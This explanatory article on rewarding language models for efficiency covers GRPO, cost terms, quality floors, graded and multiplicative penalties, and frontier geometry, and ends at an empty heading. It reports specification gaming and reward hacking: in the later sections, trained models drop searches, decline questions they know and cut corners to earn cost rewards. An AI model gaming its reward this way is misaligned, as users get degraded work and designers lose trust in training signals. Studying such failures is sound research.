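# Quality floors and graded penalties: rewarding learned systems for efficiency without losing quality

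## What does it mean to reward a system for being efficient?

An efficiency reward is a training signal that depends on both the quality of a system's output and the resources used to produce it. Developers use such rewards to train language models to write fewer tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), call fewer outside tools, hand work to cheaper models or finish sooner. Poor work usually takes fewer resources, so a model can raise its reward by leaving out the reasoning that made its answers correct, as well as by leaving out useless text. To prevent this loss of quality, designers may set a quality floor, a level of quality below which an output earns no reward, or no reward for efficiency. They may instead use a graded penalty, a deduction that grows with the quality shortfall or with the resources used.

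### Policy, reward and reinforcement learning

A language model answers a mathematics question one token at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the question and the text so far, draws one, and repeats until the answer is complete. This rule for choosing the next token is the model's *policy*. In reinforcement learning, a program scores each finished answer with a single number, the *reward*, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that high-reward answers become more probable. The aim is to maximize the average reward over the training questions.

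Suppose the quality score, Q, is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the developer deducts 0.0001 for every token. The cost, C, is the number of tokens, and the weight on cost, λ, is 0.0001. A correct answer gets a reward of 0.80 if it uses 2,000 tokens and 0.95 if it uses 500. A wrong answer gets −0.15 if it uses 1,500 tokens and −0.01 if it uses 100. Other formulas for combining quality with cost behave quite differently when quality falls.

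### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

Much of the work on efficiency rewards uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method that Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It compares each answer with other answers to the same question:

1. The current policy writes a group of G answers to one question. In the original experiments G was 64.
2. The checker scores each answer, and any charge for cost comes off, which gives the rewards R₁ to R_G.
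3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward.
4. It divides each result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread.
5. It updates the policy, making the tokens of above-average answers more probable and those of below-average answers less probable.

Steps 3 and 4 give the *advantage* of answer i:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

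As a group, the four answers scored above have a mean reward of about 0.40 and a standard deviation of about 0.48. The short correct answer gets an advantage of 1.14, the long correct one 0.83, the short wrong one −0.84 and the long wrong one −1.13. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. To restrain the update, a clip limits how much any token's probability can usefully change in one round, and a further term penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

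Only differences in reward within the group affect training. If all the answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies rare results, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. If answers are scored only as right or wrong, with no penalty for inefficiency, a wrong answer has an advantage of −1 when half the group is wrong and about −7.9 when it is the only wrong answer among 64.

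### What developers charge for

Tokens are the simplest thing to count. The total usually includes *reasoning tokens*, which a model writes before its visible answer. OpenAI bills for these tokens even though its interface hides them, according to its developer guide *Reasoning models*. Designers still have to decide which tokens count. In *FrogNano* (2026), an account of how a small coding agent learned its task, the penalty covers reasoning, ordinary text and the tokens that make up tool calls, but not the text that tools return. It begins only after a successful run exceeds an allowance.

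A *tool call* is a request to an outside program such as a search engine or a code interpreter. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists web search at $10 per 1,000 calls, plus the cost of the tokens in the search results. The indirect cost can be larger. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tool's output stays in the model's context and the model processes it again on every later turn, so one useless call makes the rest of the task more expensive.

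Other systems pass most of the work to other models, so their main expense is the price of the models they call. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 8 billion parameters to choose among tools and larger models, including GPT-5, and penalised both the dollars spent and the elapsed time. *OrcaRouter* (Bao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) is a vendor's technical report on software that picks a model for each request. The software scales quality, dollar cost and latency to run from 0 to 1, then gives them default weights of 1.0, 0.4 and 0.3 respectively.

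Latency, the time a user waits, is hard to penalize. In their survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Zhu and Li call it the essential goal in real applications, but note that most methods leave it out of their evaluations because it depends so heavily on hardware, software and model size. *Timely Machine* (2026) measures time as the sum of generation time and tool time. *MemPilot* (2026), a system for managing an agent's memory, instead uses a fixed estimate for each model, because network conditions can make measured times vary for reasons unrelated to the policy. Fewer systems penalize energy use. The reward in *Measured Joules, Learned Routes* (2026) ranks candidate models by the joules each one used on a query, which keeps the penalty within bounds but discards how many joules separate them.

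### How quality gets its score

The *checker* is whatever produces the quality score. For a question with a short, fixed answer, a program can compare the model's answer with an answer key. For code, the checker can run a test suite. For tasks that change a database, Su and colleagues compared the database's final contents with the contents that a known correct sequence of operations produces.

When a program cannot judge an answer, another model has to. A *reward model* is trained to give each answer a numerical score, typically using comparisons between answers to the same question. A *model judge* is a general-purpose language model that grades answers according to instructions. Su and colleagues used GPT-5 as a judge to decide whether two names or dates matched despite different wording. *Ring-Zero* (2026), a report on training a one-trillion-parameter model to reason, describes switching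 during training from rule-based matching to a model judge, once the problems became hard enough that a right answer could take several valid forms. Bao and colleagues add that in live service, the score may come from user feedback.

Answer keys and test suites usually mark work as right or wrong, so their scores have a built-in boundary that a designer can use as a floor. Reward models score work on a scale, and Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* that graded scores have no such boundary. Someone therefore has to choose the score at which work counts as adequate.

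### Why developers charge for cost at all

The most obvious reason to reward efficiency is money. Tom's Hardware reported in September 2026 that token use had grown more than 25-fold in a year and that companies had overrun their budgets (*Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold*). A lower price per token does not guarantee a lower total cost. In a small private test described in *Claude Opus 5 outscores Fable 5 on 8 of 13 benchmarks*, Buntz (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cost less per output token than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but more per unit of work, because it wrote 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. The difference was 21% at Opus 5's cheapest setting and 80% at high effort.

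The other reason is that training with a reward for quality alone tends to make outputs longer. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with GRPO and a reward model but no length penalty. On a benchmark of chat prompts, the average reply grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. The model's score also rose, from 77.2 to 90.6, so some of the added text may have been useful. In the same research, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters produced longer solutions to MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, without becoming more accurate. Its solutions grew from 3,994 to 5,006 tokens, while its accuracy stayed at 92.1%. Weng and colleagues measured milder growth on open-ended tasks, from 3,792 to 4,207 tokens for one model and from 6,571 to 7,199 for another.

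A reward for correctness does not depend on length. In an example from *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026), a correct answer of 50 tokens receives the same reward as one of 2,000. If more reasoning raises the chance of a correct answer even slightly, the reward favours it, however many tokens it adds. Reward models can also favour long replies, in which case verbosity raises the score without improving the answer.

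Part of the growth in answer length comes from the update rule rather than the reward. The Ring-Zero team first used a loss (the quantity that training minimises) that gave every token equal weight, so long answers counted for more than short ones. With this loss, the model's answers kept growing even on easy questions that it already answered correctly at the first attempt. In a test on a smaller model, dividing the loss by each answer's length kept the average length flat. This probably does not solve the problem completely, because the original GRPO formula already divides by length, and *OR Else* (2026) cites later work that found that the standard method is biased towards longer responses.

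Tool use shows the same tendency. Ye and colleagues examined 221 runs by two Qwen3.5 models on GAIA, a benchmark of long tasks that require tools, and judged that 68.0% of all calls could be removed without breaking the chain of evidence behind the answer. They attribute this to training objectives that don't account for the resources a call uses. They judged the calls in hindsight, however, and a search that led nowhere may still have been worth trying. A reward can also encourage extra calls directly. The reward in *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) gives credit for matching a list of required steps, and each additional call is another chance of a match, so the paper adds a penalty for calls above a budget.

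Training can also shorten responses. On AIME 2024, a harder mathematics contest, response length for the 7-billion-parameter model trained by Li and colleagues fell from 13,213 tokens to 11,079, while accuracy rose from 52.4% to 57.1%. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), training with GRPO on outcomes alone reduced response length almost to zero, without any length penalty.

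### The quality–cost frontier

We can plot each available policy as a point, with cost on the horizontal axis and quality on the vertical. A policy is on the *quality–cost frontier* if no other available policy has the same quality at lower cost or higher quality at the same cost. We can reduce the cost of a policy below the frontier without losing quality, but once it is on the frontier, any further reduction lowers quality.

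Ring-Zero gives a sense of the shape. In its last stage of training the model learned three settings, which users select through the prompt. On AIME 2026 the low setting, which averages 2,353 tokens an answer, scored 68.8%. The medium setting averages 8,085 tokens and scored 90.8%, and the high setting averages 20,817 and scored 91.4%. Going from low to medium adds 22 points for about 5,700 tokens. Going from medium to high adds 0.6 points for about 12,700. (These points trace one model's options and not the best attainable, since an earlier stage of the same model had reached 92.5%.)

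The size of the token penalty determines which setting earns the highest average reward. At the running example's penalty of 0.0001 per token, the average reward is 0.45 for the low setting, 0.10 for the medium setting, and negative for the high setting. A developer who trained with that penalty would steer the system towards 69% accuracy when 91% was achievable. With a penalty a hundred times smaller, the medium setting earns the highest average reward.

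A fall in token count therefore does not reveal by itself whether training removed waste or sacrificed quality. Weng and colleagues separated the two by comparing methods at nearly equal length. They trained Qwen3-4B on quality alone, then with each of three methods of length control, and averaged the scores on three benchmarks:

| Training | Average quality score | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
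| None (base model) | 20.46 | 3,792 |
| Quality only | 32.04 | 4,207 |
| QGLAS (Weng and colleagues) | 32.28 | 2,845 |
| GR³ (Li and colleagues) | 29.20 | 2,824 |
| GRLC (Nvidia) | 29.14 | 2,877 |

All three methods cut length by about a third relative to training on quality alone. QGLAS kept all of the average quality gain over the base model, while the other two kept about three quarters of it. Even QGLAS lost a little quality on two of the benchmarks, but it made up the difference on creative writing. The inventors of QGLAS ran this comparison. Li and colleagues tested GR³ on chat tasks they chose and found that it halved reply length relative to quality-only training and scored higher, so the same formula can reduce quality in one setting but not in another.

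The effect of rewarding efficiency can also vary with model size. Ye and colleagues trained models of three sizes to use fewer tool calls and tested them on question sets not used in training. The models with 4 and 27 billion parameters made fewer calls while maintaining or improving their success rates. The 9-billion-parameter model also made fewer calls, but its success rate fell somewhat.

Higher effort settings can also reduce quality. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 delivers near-Fable 5 performance* reported that on two benchmarks, Opus 5 scored slightly worse and cost more at its maximum effort setting than at the next one down. A developer of one coding benchmark explained that at high effort, the model tended to rewrite surrounding code when the task needed only a small fix.

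### Specification gaming and reward hacking

*Specification gaming* means scoring well on the reward as written while failing to do what its designer wanted. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Specification gaming*, an article from the AI laboratory DeepMind. A simulated robot arm was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm learned to flip the red block over, which left its bottom face on top, because this was easier than picking the block up and placing it on the other. The learning algorithm worked properly, and the fault was in the reward, which described only one feature of a stacked block.

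*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines the related idea of reward hacking. The definition compares a *true reward*, which captures what the designer wants, with a *proxy*, which is used in training. The pair is *hackable* if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each room equally. If the proxy counts only the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic scores higher than one that cleans the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible among policies that each clean a fixed set of rooms.

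Safe proxies of this sort are rare. Skalse and colleagues proved that when the comparison includes every policy, even those that choose actions at random with any probabilities, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. The definition is also strict because a pair counts as hackable if any bad switch between policies exists, whether or not training would ever make it.

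For the mathematics model, a penalty on tokens can easily make the proxy reward and the true reward rank two policies in opposite order. Suppose one policy answers 70% of questions correctly and uses 6,000 tokens on each. If a correct answer earns 1 and each token subtracts 0.0001, the policy's average reward is 0.10. A policy that guesses in 10 tokens and is right 30% of the time earns about 0.30. If the designer's true reward is accuracy, the proxy favours the worse policy.

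*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) proposes a less strict definition of reward hacking that starts from a base policy, such as the model before training. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the base policy. If the mathematics model began at 70% accuracy and training on such a proxy left it guessing answers with 30% accuracy, that is reward hacking. A fall from 70% to 69% with outputs a tenth as long also counts, unless the designer's true reward places some value on shorter outputs.

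## How does each reward design price a loss of quality?

Any reward that combines quality with efficiency implies an exchange rate between them. If a correct answer earns 1 and each token subtracts 0.0001, saving 1,000 tokens is worth a tenth of a correct answer. The designs differ in how that rate changes as quality falls, and in whether a large enough saving can offset any loss of quality.

Suppose a model can handle a task in four ways: thorough (taking great care), sound (doing an adequate job), hasty (cutting corners) and empty (returning almost nothing). Quality and cost both run from 0 to 1.

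### Additive rewards

An additive reward subtracts weighted cost from quality:

$$R = Q - \lambda C$$

| Behaviour | Q | C | Reward at λ = 0.3 | Reward at λ = 1.2 | Reward at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.71 | −0.01 | −3.05 |
| Sound | 0.85 | 0.40 | **0.73** | 0.37 | −1.15 |
| Hasty | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.52 | **0.43** | 0.05 |
| Empty | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | **0.10** |

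As λ rises, the best choice moves down the table one row at a time. Thorough has 0.10 more quality than sound and 0.40 more cost, so their rewards are equal when 0.40λ = 0.10, or λ = 0.25. Sound and hasty differ by 0.30 in both quality and cost, so they tie at λ = 1.0. Hasty and empty differ by 0.45 in quality and 0.10 in cost, so they tie at λ = 4.5. The highest reward therefore goes to sound at λ = 0.3, hasty at 1.2 and empty at 5.

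Each switching point is the quality lost divided by the cost saved. The formula treats a fall from 0.95 to 0.85, which a user might never notice, the same as a fall from 0.85 to 0.75, which might make the work useless. Li and colleagues call this the compensatory effect of additive rewards. They also show that under GRPO the length term has the same weight in the advantage regardless of answer quality, so it can steer training even when quality gives the model little to learn from.

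### One weight for easy and hard tasks

A weight that removes waste on one task can make another not worth attempting. Feng, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, derive a limit. Let L* be the smallest number of tokens in which a model can solve a problem. A correct answer of that length earns 1 − λL*, and an empty wrong answer earns 0, so the correct answer earns more only if

$$\lambda < \frac{1}{L^*}$$

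Before training, the larger of their two models averaged 687 tokens on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and 12,228 on AIME 2024. If the problems needed those lengths, the limits on the weight would be about 0.0015 for GSM8K and 0.00008 for AIME. A developer who wants one weight for both sets has to use the smaller number, and at that weight halving a GSM8K answer raises its reward by less than 0.03.

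The limit on λ is lower still for hard problems, because the model sometimes fails to solve them. If it succeeds with probability p, its expected reward is p − λL*, so λ has to stay below p/L*. The same model solved 52.7% of the AIME problems, which lowers the limit to about 0.00004. When Feng and colleagues trained with a uniform penalty, accuracy fell sharply on the harder MATH500 questions but stayed high on the easier ones.

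To fix this, they multiply the length penalty by 1 − cos(πρ/2), where ρ is the share of the group's answers that are correct. The multiplier is 0.08 when a quarter of the answers are correct, 0.29 when half are, and 1 when all are. The penalty runs from 0 for the shortest answer in the group to 1 for the longest. If any answer in the group is wrong, ρ is below 1, so even the longest correct answer earns more than zero and every wrong one earns zero or less. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) scales the penalty on correct answers by a power of the same success rate. It applies a fixed weight to wrong answers and the full penalty to any answer that reaches the length limit, so that a model cannot exploit the relaxed penalty by never finishing.

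A low success rate doesn't always mean that a question needs a longer answer, however, since a model may fail it at any length. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) instead compares the accuracy of short and long answers to each question. Its reward subtracts the answer's length, as a fraction of the maximum, if short answers are more accurate, and adds it if long answers are. The paper calls correctness the principal term, but the correctness and length terms have the same range. When the reward adds length, a wrong answer of maximum length therefore gets 1, about as much as a very short correct answer.

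Another approach compares each answer's length with the rest of its group, since harder questions tend to get longer answers. *ERR+* (2026) subtracts the group's mean length from each answer's length and divides by the standard deviation. It then applies the tanh function to keep the result between −1 and 1, so that one very long answer cannot obscure the differences among the others.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the length differences. In a group of two, answers of 100 and 102 tokens lie exactly one standard deviation from their mean, and so do answers of 1,000 and 3,000 tokens. A saving of two tokens then earns as much as a saving of 2,000. Li and colleagues attribute a failure of a similar reward, by Arora and Zanette, to this division. As a model's answers to easy questions converge on similar lengths, tiny differences start to carry large penalties. After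 800 steps with that reward at its higher weight, a small model scored 60.5% on MATH500, against 87.2% with plain GRPO. On the much harder AIME 2024, the two methods produced about the same score.

### A hard floor, and the rule it needs

A hard floor at 0.8 pays the additive reward to outputs that reach it and nothing to the rest:

$$R = \begin{cases} Q - \lambda C & \text{if } Q \ge 0.8 \\ 0 & \text{if } Q < 0.8 \end{cases}$$

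At λ = 1.2, hasty is the best choice under the additive reward. With the floor, hasty's reward is 0 and sound's is 0.37, so sound becomes the best choice at the same weight.

At λ = 5 it no longer helps. Sound passes and earns −1.15, while hasty and empty fail and earn 0, so a model earns more by failing. Sound's reward turns negative once λ exceeds 0.85/0.40, or about 2.1. Thorough's reward is already negative at λ = 1.2, where it earns −0.01, slightly less than an empty output.

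To prevent this, the lowest reward for a passing output has to exceed the highest reward for a failing one. Suppose the floor is τ and no output costs more than C_max. A passing output then earns at least τ − λC_max, and a failing one earns 0, so the rule holds whenever

$$\lambda < \frac{\tau}{C_{\max}}$$

With a floor of 0.8 and a maximum cost of 0.80, λ has to stay below 1. A designer who wants a larger weight can add a bonus for passing. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *xRouter*, trained a model to answer questions itself or pass them to other models, with the reward

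$$R = \text{success} \times (K - \lambda C)$$

where success is 1 or 0 and K is a fixed bonus. They summarise the design as "no success, no reward". The formula alone does not guarantee that success pays, because K also has to exceed λC_max. At λ = 5, a bonus of 5 would give sound 3, thorough 1 and the two failing behaviours 0. Since K is the same for every success, quality above the floor earns nothing extra, and the cheapest passing output wins at any positive λ.

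Other designs instead limit how much length can change the reward. *Compress the Easy, Explore the Hard* (2026) penalizes only correct answers for length and never lets the length term fall below −0.9. If a correct answer earns 1 and the term has a weight of 1, the longest correct answer still earns 0.1. Once the term reaches −0.9, however, making a correct answer longer no longer lowers its reward. In *ERR+*, the length term can add or subtract at most α, and a wrong answer can lose reward for being long but cannot gain any for being short. A correct answer therefore never scores below a wrong one if its base reward is at least α higher.

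Yang, Lin and Yu (2025), in *Think When You Need*, build the rule into a reward based on comparisons. Each answer meets every other answer in its group of N:

- If one is correct and the other wrong, the correct one gains α and the wrong one loses α.
- If both are correct, the shorter one gains 1 and the longer one loses 1.
- If both are wrong, neither gains anything.

The lowest total for a correct answer is α − (N − 2), when one answer is wrong and all the other correct ones are shorter. The highest total for a wrong answer is −α, when only one answer is correct. Yang and colleagues therefore require α > (N − 2)/2. For groups of eight this means α > 3, and they used 5. Their condition is stricter than necessary for GRPO, because the two extreme cases come from different groups. In the group with one wrong answer, that answer loses to all seven others and gets −7α, while the longest correct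 answer gets α − 6. Any α above 0.75 keeps the correct answer's total higher.

*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) compared rewarding brevity only in correct answers with rewarding it in all answers. Rewarding it in all answers led to lower accuracy and, less obviously, longer outputs. The paper's explanation is that short wrong answers and long correct ones received similar rewards, so the model had less incentive to shorten the correct ones.

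A cost cap sets a threshold on cost instead of quality. For example, the reward can be Q when C is within a limit and zero otherwise. On the menu above, a limit of 0.5 selects sound and a limit of 0.3 selects hasty, regardless of their quality.

### A graded penalty below the floor

A designer can keep the floor but replace the sudden loss of reward with a deduction that grows with the shortfall. With a weight on cost of 1.2, such a reward is

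$$R = -1.2\,C - \mu \cdot \max(0,\ 0.8 - Q)$$

where μ sets the steepness. Thorough and sound clear the floor and pay only for their cost, so they earn −0.96 and −0.48. Hasty falls 0.25 short and earns −0.12 − 0.25μ. Empty falls 0.70 short and earns −0.70μ. Sound beats hasty when

$$-0.48 > -0.12 - 0.25\mu, \quad \text{that is, when } \mu > \frac{0.36}{0.25} = 1.44$$

Sound beats empty at any μ above about 0.69, so once μ exceeds 1.44 the graded penalty picks the same behaviour as the hard floor. At λ = 5, where the simple hard floor fails, the graded penalty still picks sound if μ is above 6. This is possible because the designer can make the penalty for failing as large as necessary, whereas the hard floor fixes the reward for failure at zero. A graded penalty also ranks the failures. With μ = 2, hasty earns −0.62 and empty −1.40, so a model that cannot yet reach the floor still gains by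 moving towards it.

The equivalence depends on which options are available. Suppose we add a near miss with a quality of 0.79 and a cost of 0.35. Its shortfall is only 0.01, and at λ = 1.2 it saves 0.06 in weighted cost relative to sound, so μ has to exceed 6 for sound to score higher. The hard floor rejects the near miss regardless of the saving. In general, μ has to exceed the weighted cost that a model can save per unit of shortfall, and the designer may not know that number in advance.

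Squaring the shortfall greatly reduces the penalty for near misses. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks*, describe a scheme for paying the operators of computers that run language models for a shared network. The reward starts with weighted quality minus weighted cost, then subtracts (τ − Q)² if quality Q is below a threshold τ, and adds a capped bonus for combining quality with low cost. If τ is 0.8, the near miss loses 0.0001, hasty loses 0.0625 and empty loses 0.49. Adding this penalty to the additive reward on the menu raises the λ at which sound gives way to hasty from 1.0 to only about 1.21. A designer could multiply the square by a coefficient, but ruling out the near miss in the example above would take a coefficient of 600, compared with 6 for the linear penalty.

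In a simulation by Tian and colleagues, the cheapest model earned an average of 0.630, nearly as much as the best model's 0.682, even though its answers overlapped far less with the reference answers (0.205 against 0.541). The squared penalty probably explains only part of this small difference in earnings. The bonus also favours cheap models, and the payments depended on scores from automatic evaluators, which may have been higher for the weak model's answers than the overlap measure would suggest.

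### Multiplicative rewards

A multiplicative reward scales quality down as cost rises. The simplest ratio, Q/C, is useless here, since an empty output with zero cost would earn an infinite reward. Adding 1 to the denominator solves this:

$$R = \frac{Q}{1 + \alpha C}$$

At α = 1, sound has the highest reward at 0.61, compared with 0.53 for thorough and 0.50 for hasty. At α = 5, hasty ranks first with 0.37, compared with 0.28 for sound. Empty ranks first only when α exceeds 45, the point at which hasty's reward falls to 0.55/5.5 = 0.10 and matches empty's. If empty had a quality of exactly zero, it would never rank first under this design, but it would still rank first under an additive reward at any λ above 5.5.

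The protection comes from scaling the value of a saving by quality. A saving that raises the cost factor from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.085 to the reward of a sound output but only 0.01 to that of an empty one. Li and colleagues show that when quality is either 1 or 0, a multiplicative reward is identical to a hard gate that penalizes only correct answers for length. With graded scores, it acts as a soft gate, so outputs of middling quality keep a moderate incentive to reduce cost. Hasty is the best choice for every α between 2.2 and 45.

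GR³ bases its length penalty on the answer's length divided by the group's average length. Two correct answers of 100 and 102 tokens differ in reward by about 0.004, and answers of 1,000 and 3,000 tokens by about 0.19, so the formula avoids the oversensitivity that comes from dividing by the standard deviation. GRPO can bring some of that oversensitivity back when it normalises the rewards. The right penalty strength, α, varied widely between tasks. GR³ used 0.33 for mathematics and code, which leaves an average-length answer with 75% of its quality score, and 0.00133 for chat, which leaves 99.9%.

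A multiplicative penalty doesn't account for differences in difficulty unless it includes some adjustment of this kind. *CODA* (2026) points out that a uniform multiplicative penalty on length, like a uniform additive one, may be too weak on easy questions and too strong on hard ones.

Pulishetty, Ghantasala and colleagues (2025), in *One Head, Many Models*, compared an additive with a multiplicative reward in software that chooses a language model for each question. If w is the amount a user is willing to pay, which works as the inverse of a weight on cost, the two rewards are

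$$R_1 = Q - \frac{C}{w}, \qquad R_2 = Q \cdot e^{-C/w}$$

They tested both with an oracle, an ideal router that is given the quality and cost of each model's answer in advance. They varied w for four pools of models and measured a frontier score and sensitivity. The frontier score is the area under the curve of quality against cost, divided by the range of costs. Sensitivity is the average change in quality as w changes on a logarithmic scale.

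| Model pool | Frontier score, linear | Frontier score, exponential | Sensitivity, linear | Sensitivity, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.856 | 0.842 | 0.0155 | 0.0035 |
| 2 | 0.833 | 0.834 | 0.0213 | 0.0027 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.874 | 0.0260 | 0.0040 |
| 4 | 0.804 | 0.836 | 0.0258 | 0.0019 |

The exponential reward made quality between 4 and 14 times less sensitive to w, and neither reward had a consistently better frontier. Pulishetty and colleagues attribute the stability to the exponential factor being bounded, unlike the linear penalty. However, five of the benchmarks mark answers simply as right or wrong. On those, the exponential reward is positive for every correct answer and zero for every wrong one, so w has no effect and the oracle always picks the cheapest correct model. A user who would accept more errors for a lower bill cannot get that by lowering w. The exponential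 reward's advantage may also be smaller without an oracle. When learned predictors replaced it on the first pool, the two rewards' frontier scores were 0.726 and 0.727.

### Points that no weight can select

Each of the four behaviours on the menu maximises an additive reward at some λ, because each extra unit of cost adds less quality than the one before. Real frontiers need not have this shape. A fifth behaviour, brisk, with a quality of 0.69 and a cost of 0.25, would belong on the frontier, since it has higher quality than hasty and a lower cost than sound. However, it would lie just below the straight line between them, which passes through a quality of 0.70 at that cost. Brisk would earn a higher reward than hasty only if λ were below 0.93, and a higher reward than sound only if λ were above 1.07, so no λ would make it the best choice.

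Researchers have known about this limitation for decades. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, examined it for optimisation problems with several objectives. All the outcomes with the same additive reward lie on a straight line. Maximising the reward means sliding that line upwards to the last point where it touches the frontier, and that point is never in a dent. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) makes the same geometric argument about training language models with fixed weights. Trying many weights does not help. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) tested a linear method with 11 sets of weights in small simulated environments, and it still missed solutions in the dented parts of the frontier. A method that kept track of all the undominated options, instead of reducing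 them to a single score, found most of those solutions.

Multiplication only partly solves the problem. The reward Q/(1 + αC) also has straight lines of equal reward, so it cannot select brisk either. The exponential reward has curved lines and can select brisk, but only in a narrow range of settings (C/w between 1.39C and 1.51C), and it would fail to select an option in a deeper dent. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025), a statistics paper, reports the same limitation for an objective that multiplies two benefits. A hard floor can select an option in a dent because it removes competitors whose quality is below the floor. With a floor of 0.65 and λ = 1.2, brisk earns 0.39, sound 0.37 and hasty nothing.

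How much this matters depends on whether the developer cares about average quality or the quality each user gets. A model that chooses sound half the time and hasty half the time has an average quality of 0.70 at an average cost of 0.25, which is slightly better than brisk. The dent therefore does no harm if only the average matters, but if every user needs a quality of at least 0.65, the mixture falls short for half of them.

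### The trade that a gate leaves open

A gate judges each finished output, but a model chooses how to work before it knows whether it will succeed. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 − λC and a wrong one earns nothing. A short attempt is correct 75% of the time and costs 0.2. A long attempt is correct 90% of the time and costs 1.0. Their expected rewards are

$$0.75(1 - 0.2\lambda) = 0.75 - 0.15\lambda \quad \text{and} \quad 0.90(1 - \lambda) = 0.90 - 0.90\lambda$$

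The short attempt has the higher expected reward once λ exceeds 0.2. At λ = 0.5, every correct answer still gets a higher reward than every wrong one, so the reward satisfies the rule for passing and failing outputs. But the expected reward is 0.675 for the short attempt and 0.45 for the long one, so training pushes the model towards the short attempt, which is wrong 25% of the time instead of 10%.

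The gate hardly changes this trade-off. If the penalty applied to wrong answers as well, the short attempt would score higher above λ = 0.19. Doubling the success bonus K only doubles the λ at which the short attempt scores higher. The multiplicative reward 1/(1 + αC) for correct answers also favors the short attempt once α exceeds about 0.26. Protecting the success rate requires a constraint on average quality, which the developer can enforce by adjusting λ during training.

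Results from Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, fit this account. They trained one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a linear length penalty, and another on correctness alone with a closely related algorithm. On GSM8K, the copy trained on correctness alone scored 85.1% with 1,921 tokens per answer, and the penalized copy scored 76.1% with 421. If correct answers had those average lengths and only correct answers were penalized, the penalized copy would have the higher expected reward at any penalty above 0.00007 per token. On the harder AIME 2025, the penalized copy scored only slightly lower, 23.3% against 25.0%, and its answers were 9% shorter.

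Peng and colleagues argue that a fixed penalty suppresses necessary reasoning on hard problems and is too weak to remove waste on easy ones. In this comparison, though, the model lost the most accuracy on the easiest benchmark. Short attempts at grade-school problems usually succeed, so the model shortened its output by 78%, with a 9-point loss of accuracy.

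## What do systems do when cost is rewarded and quality is not protected?

Training tends to find the behaviour that takes the least work and still earns reward, which often means dropping a whole step. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, systems stopped searching, stopped attempting tasks, declined to answer questions they knew the answers to, or stopped calling the stronger models they needed. None of them had to deceive a checker. Two of the experiments penalised errors rather than resource use, but a system can avoid either penalty by doing nothing.

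### Stopping the search

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SlimSearcher*, trained a model to answer questions by searching the web. Their reward multiplies three terms:

$$R = Q \times r_{\text{tool}} \times r_{\text{len}}$$

Q is either 1 or 0, so it acts as a hard gate. The second term compares an attempt's tool calls with the fewest made by any successful attempt in the group, and the third does the same for tokens. An attempt that matches that minimum for tool calls gets a multiplier of 1, and one that makes twice as many calls gets 0.54.

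Xie and colleagues tested the gate by removing Q and training again. Both versions used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model already fine-tuned on examples of successful searches.

| Benchmark | Accuracy with gate | Tool calls with gate | Accuracy without gate | Tool calls without gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 69.9% | 20.13 | 13.6% | 0.07 |
| BrowseComp | 32.8% | 47.22 | 0.7% | 0.20 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 77.0% | 10.87 | 44.0% | 1.42 |
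| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 19.51 | 12.4% | 1.17 |

Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 66.5% on GAIA with 24.46 calls per question, so training with the gate improved both figures. The model trained without the gate averaged 0.07 calls per question, so it answered at least 93% of the GAIA questions without searching.

The ungated model stopped searching but kept writing. It wrote 4,239 tokens per GAIA question, compared with 7,237 with the gate, so Xie and colleagues' description of its answers as immediate and vacuous seems slightly inaccurate. The formula may explain why only the searching stopped. It divides an attempt's excess calls by the group's minimum, plus a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. Once the minimum is zero calls, an attempt with even one call gets a multiplier of practically zero. The token term doesn't drop this sharply, because every attempt has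 to write something and its minimum is never zero.

This test is extreme because removing Q left a reward based on cost alone, so the result doesn't show whether an additive reward with a modest weight on cost would have led to the same outcome.

### Stopping the attempt

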